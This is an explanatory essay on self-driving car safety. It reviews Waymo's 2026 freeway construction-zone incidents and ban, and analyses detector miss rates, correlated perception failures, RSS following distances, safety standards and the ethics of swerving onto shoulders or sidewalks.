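Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Before the latest pause, it used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

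Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

According to the report, the cause was software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update was meant to improve both behaviours and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passenger trips returned gradually from late July.

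The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

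On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The department called the cars' repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

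To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. None of these accounts reports that a car failed to detect a worker. The failure Waymo acknowledged in the spring was in recognizing signs and closed zones. In November, Waymo still had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways.

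During construction, a detector or planner that relies on a road's usual layout could be wrong about the lane as well as the shoulder.

### Stopping in the lane or on the shoulder

When a car stops in its own lane, the main danger is being hit from behind. Drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, according to studies that Exponent cites. A driver who then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 118 to 147 metres to stop from 65 mph, but 31 to 42 metres from 25 mph. Stopping in a lane is therefore much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. The stopped car can also block an ambulance or fire engine.

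A car stopped on the shoulder is still close to traffic. On a 3-metre shoulder, a car 1.8 metres wide leaves at most 1.2 metres between itself and the traffic lane, and a truck 2.6 metres wide leaves at most 40 centimetres. A passing driver may drift into the stopped vehicle. Passengers who get out, and the crew who come to collect the vehicle, may have to stand beside fast traffic. The car also has to reach the shoulder without hitting anyone.

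Whether it is safer for a car to stop in its lane or pull over depends on how long it will be stationary. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hit each minute, and one on the shoulder has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Over a 30-minute wait for a crew, the risk is about 1.5% in the lane and 0.03% on the shoulder. Pulling over is then safer unless the manoeuvre itself has about a 1.5% or greater chance of causing an equally serious collision.

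On a quiet street, waiting one minute in the lane for remote staff might add a risk of only 1 in 50,000, which is tiny compared with the danger of driving off when someone may be under the car.

Calculating real rates would require records of how often and how long vehicles stop in each place, which crash counts alone don't include. The hardest case is a car that has just hit someone on a freeway. Moving the car could drag the person, but staying leaves both in the path of traffic, and remote staff may have only seconds to decide.

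## Setting safety margins when detection differs by location

Before a car leaves its lane to avoid an obstacle or pull over, its software has to decide how far to trust a report that the space beside it is clear. This depends on both how often the detector misses people and how many people are likely to be there. A good detector beside a crowded sidewalk can be more dangerous than a poor one beside a strip where hardly anyone stands.

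### The chance that a "clear" strip is occupied

Let q be the probability that someone is on the strip the car would enter, m the miss rate there, and f the chance that the system reports a person on an empty strip. The system reports the strip clear in two situations. Either someone is there and the system misses them, which has probability qm, or the strip is empty and there is no false alarm, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − f). Therefore:

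P(occupied | reported clear) = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f))

The inputs in this table are invented, and f is 2% throughout.

| Strip | Occupied (q) | Miss rate (m) | Chance that someone is there despite a "clear" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk, good detection | 20% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Sidewalk, poor detection | 20% | 30% | 7.1% |
| Freeway shoulder | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15% |
| Shoulder beside a broken-down car | 50% | 30% | 23% |

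On the sidewalk, a sixfold increase in the miss rate makes an undetected person between five and six times as likely. The freeway shoulder is safer than either sidewalk despite its poor detection, because almost nobody is there. A broken-down car makes people there much more likely, so the planner should treat a stopped vehicle as evidence that people are nearby, even if the object list contains none.

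The false-alarm rate has much less effect on this risk. Raising f from 2% to 20% increases the risk in the second row only from 7.1% to 8.6%. The main drawback is that the car then rejects a fifth of the empty strips it could have used.

### Where the choice between braking and swerving changes

Suppose a car cannot stop before it reaches a pallet. If it brakes, the collision has a 2% chance of killing someone. If it swerves onto the sidewalk, it avoids the pallet but hits anyone standing there, with an 80% chance of killing them. These figures are invented too.

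| Manoeuvre | Chance of a death |
|---|---|
| Brake | 2% |
| Swerve, miss rate 5% | 1.0% |
| Swerve, miss rate 30% | 5.7% |

Braking and swerving are equally dangerous when the chance of a hidden person is 2/80, or 2.5%. On this sidewalk, that corresponds to a miss rate of about 10%. If a planner used an overall miss rate of 5% when the sidewalk's rate was 30%, it would swerve even though swerving was almost three times as dangerous as braking.

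If the obstacle is a person, braking might leave a 20% chance of a death, and swerving is then less likely to kill someone at either miss rate. This holds even with a detector that never reports anyone on the sidewalk, because the chance that someone is there is then about 20% and the chance of a death 16%. A planner that only minimised expected deaths would therefore swerve onto a sidewalk without any information about whether someone was there. The calculation understates the risk of swerving because it leaves out loss of control and assumes that the strip holds at most one person. Better figures could still favour swerving in some emergencies, so engineers who want to rule out such a swerve need a reason other than the number of deaths.

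### Five looks at the same person

If a system misses 30% of people in a single frame, its chance of missing the same person five frames in a row is 0.24% (0.3⁵) only if each miss is independent of the others.

Suppose instead that the detector always misses 20% of the people on the strip, perhaps because they are crouching or half hidden, and misses the rest at random in 12.5% of frames. The miss rate in a single frame is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But the chance of missing someone in all five frames is 20%, and more frames would not lower it. With f still at 2%, the chance that someone is on a "clear" sidewalk is 4.9%, compared with 0.06% if the misses were independent.

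*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) describes misses of this kind by the vision system that had trouble with yellow clothing. With a little random noise added to the video, the system failed to detect people through long sequences in which they filled much of the picture.

The cause of a miss determines how much another look helps. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, contrasts rain, which causes position errors that can be treated as independent of each other, with a reflective car body, which keeps causing the same error. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) proposes marking each tracked object as "detectable" or not. A tracker can then treat an object the detector has just missed as likely to be missed again in the next frame.

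Long gaps in detection are also worse than frequent short ones. In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but no rarer after that. The length of the gaps mattered much more. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The probability of 14 misses in a row would be about one in 21 million if 30% of frames failed independently, but one in five if the detector never detected 20% of such cars.

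Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes three separately built subsystems that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem has a dangerous miss once in 100,000 hours and the misses are independent, two or more fail together no more than three times in 10 billion hours. But if one in ten of those misses has a cause that affects all three subsystems, they fail together about once in a million hours, a thousand times the paper's target rate of one dangerous mistake in a billion hours.

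The paper argues that nearly independent errors are plausible because radar, cameras and lidar have different weaknesses. However, preliminary experiments in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) suggest that neural networks can make related errors even when they use different data, though the experiments did not compare sensors as different as cameras and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that delayed data or a misaligned sensor can corrupt the combined result while every sensor appears to be working. A map filter that removes objects on the shoulder after the sensor results are merged would also be a shared cause of missed detections, no matter how many sensors the car has.

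### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the voting scheme to make sensing reliable enough for a car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of rules for safe driving decisions. RSS calculates how much room a car needs if other road users behave badly within reasonable limits. For a car following another, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is:

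d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is the weakest braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 22 metres. For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero, so the gap is 47 metres.

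When two cars approach head-on, RSS adds their stopping distances together and assumes weaker braking from the driver on the correct side. With the same values, but braking of only 4 m/s² for that driver, a car in the oncoming lane needs a gap of 112 metres. A similar formula gives the safe sideways gap, and RSS classes a situation as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways gaps are too small.

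Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules. Their assumptions about pedestrians depend on the road. On a residential street, a car must allow for a standing person to move about 50 centimetres before stopping again. On a fast road with a sidewalk, it may assume that people on the sidewalk will stay there.

That assumption is reasonable for a car that stays in its lane. RSS allows an evasive manoeuvre out of the lane only if the car also keeps a safe distance from everyone else. The car can check this only for people it has detected, so a swerve towards someone it has missed passes the check.

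RSS requires the car to assume that someone may be in any hidden place, moving at any reasonable speed. But this rule gives no protection if the detector misses a person standing in plain view on the shoulder, because that person is not in a hidden place. The proof then depends entirely on the claim that such misses are extremely rare.

Extra distance doesn't protect a person the sensors miss, because there is no reported position to add it to. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes adding distance in case the sensors are slightly wrong about an object's position, which helps when the software places a person half a metre from where they really stand. The same article argues that missing an object 50 metres off the road should not count as a sensing failure, because the car would have driven the same way had it detected the object. This is sensible at 50 metres,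 but if engineers apply it to a person 4 metres from the car's path, the miss won't count as a failure until the car needs that space.

*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) extends RSS-style distances to cars that have a free lane or shoulder beside them. Since swerving at high speed takes less room than braking, such a car could follow the one ahead more closely. It would then need to detect people on the shoulder even in ordinary driving, because if it is too close to stop and someone is standing there, it can neither brake nor swerve safely.

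### Three industry standards

IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a model such as RSS has to include, for instance how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move, but it does not set their values. The standard helps a regulator compare two companies' models, but its assumptions do not cover whether a detector finds those road users.

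In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) criticise fixed limits of this kind for being rigid and ignoring uncertainty. Their proposal uses a test from US negligence law that requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

ISO 21448 is a better match for missed people on shoulders than the older ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, which could include a crouching person on an unlit shoulder. However, the standard sets no maximum miss rate for shoulders, and a company won't test for a condition it never thinks of.

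UL 4600, first issued in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. An assessor could use it to ask for evidence that the car checks a shoulder adequately before entering it. The standard lets the developer decide how much evidence is enough, so a weak argument could be accepted if the assessor doesn't challenge it.

Koopman, the main technical contributor to UL 4600, said in the 2021 discussion that no company should deploy vehicles without meeting the safety standards ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, as well as a cybersecurity standard. He said many developers would not commit to following them in any substantive way.

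### Working back from the manoeuvre

Engineers can also use the maneuvers a car might make to calculate where it needs good perception. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a car's perception can be adequate overall but insufficient in one region around it. It cites Ye and Wang (2022), who used the shape of a freeway entrance and the speeds involved to calculate the detection ranges and angles a car needs to merge. The same method would work for a shoulder.

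*CODEI* (2025) automates the idea by simulating many drives and recording every place and time at which the planner checks for a collision. It then works out where a moving object would have had to start to be there at that time. Perception must work at those starting points. If the simulated drives included swerves onto the shoulder, the starting points would include places beyond the shoulder from which people could walk into the car's path.

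*Check Your Blind Spots* (Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct version. The system first runs a detector on a small, low-resolution copy of the camera image. It then places an imaginary object at each point of a grid on the ground and tests whether the planner would act differently. The detector runs again at higher resolution only on the places where the planner would act differently and on the detected objects that the current action depends on.

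On three driving datasets, the system chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames while processing about a quarter of the pixels. It also found 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists whom the first pass missed and the car should have braked for. Although most of these people remained undetected, processing the whole image at a moderately higher resolution found at most 21% of them.

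The main tests used a planner that could only brake. For this planner, the places worth checking form a corridor 2.4 metres wide and up to 80 metres long, so the system never looks for unseen people on the shoulder. Once the car is braking hard, it has no stronger action to take, so nowhere is worth checking. If it then swerved, it would enter a space it had examined only at low resolution.

Another test used a planner that chooses among 15 fixed paths. With this planner, an object beside the current path can matter because it blocks an alternative. The system matched the full-resolution choice in 97.8% of 12,146 scenes. For the system to check the shoulder in time, engineers would have to include an escape path along it among the planner's options before the emergency begins.

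Many other methods don't account for the car leaving its lane. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reviews methods that select the most relevant pedestrians based on everywhere a car or a person could be within a set time. One assumes that the car stays in its lane, so a person too far away to reach that lane in time counts as irrelevant, even if a swerving car would hit them.

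*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid it. To pass a half-metre-wide person with a half-metre margin, a 1.8-metre-wide car must keep its centre at least 1.65 metres from the person's. The car doesn't need to avoid someone standing 4 metres from its path, so missing them scores zero until the path leads onto the shoulder. Weights based on the car's usual path have the same problem, as do the penalties in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which apply to misses inside zones defined by RSS.

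A company also needs a limit on how many missed detections it can accept. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates one from a target failure rate for the whole vehicle. Using recorded highway traffic, it estimates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can lead to a vehicle failure, because the rest happen when nothing dangerous is nearby. If the target is one failure per million hours, the car can have about five severe errors in that time. This method would allow far more errors on the shoulder, since a car rarely drives there. That limit is appropriate on average but much too loose when the car swerves, so the shoulder needs a separate target that applies whenever the car is about to enter it.

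*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the uncertainties in each sensor channel into a single quantity, the minimum distance at which the channel locates an object accurately enough. It keeps the full range of values instead of reducing them to pass or fail. For a car that needs 68 metres of clear shoulder to swerve at 45 mph, this approach suggests measuring the share of people on shoulders whom the car detects from at least that far away.

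### Four ways to add a margin

Slowing down in advance is the most robust choice, because it helps even if the detector misses someone. At 25 mph, a car with a half-second reaction time that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 13.4 metres. At 30 mph, the same car would hit a person at that distance at 19 mph. Driving 5 mph slower adds about seven seconds on a 500-metre street. Slowing down everywhere would be impractical, but the software can reserve it for places with a school, a line of parked cars or a broken-down vehicle.

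*VLM-CASE* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to the RSS following distance, adding a buffer that grows as speed increases or visibility worsens and is zero when visibility is perfect. With an invented base of 2 metres plus half a second of travel, the full buffer at 20 m/s would be 12 metres. It depends on how well the car can see ahead, so a planner would need another measure for the shoulder.

A second choice is to treat unobserved space as occupied. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies this to robots, which need more than an empty detection result before they may enter a corridor. In traffic, a car that had to be certain a turn was safe might never make one at an ordinary intersection. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a left turn across a lane hidden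 by waiting vehicles. Even if the oncoming driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, the turn is certain to be safe only when hidden traffic is travelling at 17 mph or less.

Planners can avoid some unnecessary caution by placing imaginary road users only where they could affect the car. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) does this for hidden vehicles and pedestrians, and warns that putting a stationary vehicle at every hidden point would scatter the risk and be dangerous and inefficient. Emergency swerves are easier to handle than left turns because cars turn left every day but seldom need the shoulder. Refusing to enter a shoulder that the sensors can't see would therefore seldom restrict the car.

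The third choice is to require stronger evidence before entering an off-lane area. Engineers could use one confidence threshold for braking and a lower one for ruling out an escape route. Suppose the lower threshold cuts the miss rate on the sidewalk from 30% to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 20%. The chance that someone is on the sidewalk when the detector reports no one falls from 7.1% to 3.0%. The car rejects one empty strip in five, but these false alarms don't make it brake. They only rule out an escape route that it rarely uses. A lower threshold can't help if the detector produces no box for a person.

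The car also needs the evidence early enough to stop. For stop signs, Vassilev and colleagues require detection confidence to be stable at 0.75 or higher while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. They warn that a sudden drop in confidence could make a car release its brakes too soon.

However, a detector's confidence is a poor guide to the size of a safety margin. In the robot study, a margin based only on confidence would have been smallest for the closest and most dangerous type of object. Of the 973 detections, 89 had no usable confidence score. The researchers kept these and treated them as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles.

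*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) comes closest to a margin that depends on location. It uses the probability of detecting a hazard at each position relative to the robot to calculate how far the robot can safely travel. A car could use a similar calculation with separate probabilities for the lane, shoulder and sidewalk. Nobody has published the measurements needed to set those probabilities, which would also have to account for repeated misses of the same person.

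Finally, engineers can restrict the car's escape routes. They might forbid sidewalks, allow a shoulder only after the sensors have measured it as clear, and allow the oncoming lane only at low speed. Engineers can set such a rule without estimating the miss rate on a sidewalk, but the car will sometimes hit something it could have steered around.

This caution can also hurt people, because it can make a car brake more, and a car behind might run into it. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) trained simulated drivers on deliberately disturbed perception. In most of the test situations, these drivers braked at least three to five times as much as drivers trained on correct perception.

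In a worked example, Kraus and colleagues compare the burden of stopping abruptly with the expected loss from not stopping when a child runs after a ball. In a quiet neighbourhood, they put the burden at 28,000 and the expected loss at about 1.16 million, so the car should stop. On a busy highway, they put the burden at 1.88 million, because the car behind would hit the stopping car, and the expected loss at 868,000, so by this test the car need not stop.

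The highway burden is slightly higher than the 1.87 million the paper assigns to a death, which implies that a fatal rear-end crash is practically certain. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the chance of such a crash were 10%, the burden would fall to about 190,000 and the car should brake for the child. Engineers therefore need real rear-end crash rates as much as real miss rates.

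### The ethics of swerving

Public debate about such choices often starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Basl and Behrends describe a version with a self-driving car, in which a group of pedestrians runs into the street and the car can avoid them only by turning and killing someone on the sidewalk.

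Koopman objects that such puzzles assume the car can assess the scene perfectly and predict how each action will affect each person. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, adds that real perception is uncertain and that situations with only two deadly outcomes are very rare. Learner drivers are taught to slow down when they turn into a narrow street, in case something appears. Kuipers calls such moments "upstream decision points" and holds developers responsible for ensuring that the car recognises them. The approach to the line of cars outside the school in Santa Monica was one such point.

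Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities, not one choice with known results, so engineers should pay more attention to the goals they set for the whole series.

Uncertainty isn't a good reason to discard the thought experiments, though. Basl and Behrends point out that a philosopher can easily invent a switch with only an 80% chance of working. Similarly, one can ask whether a car may enter a sidewalk when there is a 7% chance that an undetected person is there. Roff reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin also defends trolley cases, because they isolate the questions of whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think about the answer and so bear more responsibility for it.

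In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but it ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also rejected sacrificing people who were not involved in creating the risk. Someone on a sidewalk is a clear example, so under this rule a car may not save a group in the road by driving at a pedestrian it has detected on the sidewalk.

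One objection to forbidding swerves is that this choice also kills people. Using the earlier figures, in 1,000 emergencies with a person in the lane, 200 people die if the cars brake. If the cars instead swerve onto sidewalks that their systems classify as clear, about 10 people die with a 5% miss rate and about 57 with a 30% miss rate. An engineer who forbids the swerve has accepted the 200 deaths in advance, and some of those killed may be children or people with every right to be in the road.

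The commission's principle doesn't clearly forbid this kind of swerve, since the car isn't aiming at anyone and has some evidence that the space is empty. But the swerve moves part of the danger onto people who faced none, and at some level of risk, believing the space was clear is no longer an excuse. The principle doesn't specify that level.

The reply is strongest when engineers know the miss rate and braking is likely to kill. Without a measured rate, they can't tell whether the swerve would kill 10 people or many more, and the people on the sidewalk would bear the risk. That is a good reason to make braking the default and to require evidence for each kind of place before allowing a car to swerve there.

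Even a measured average miss rate can hide an unfair distribution of risk. Koopman warns that people who look unlike those in the training data, such as wheelchair users, are more likely to go undetected. An average miss rate of 10% could mean 5% for eight people in nine and 50% for the ninth. If the ninth person is a road worker in a yellow vest, a rule that lets the car swerve onto shoulders it classifies as clear puts much of the danger on someone whose job requires standing there.
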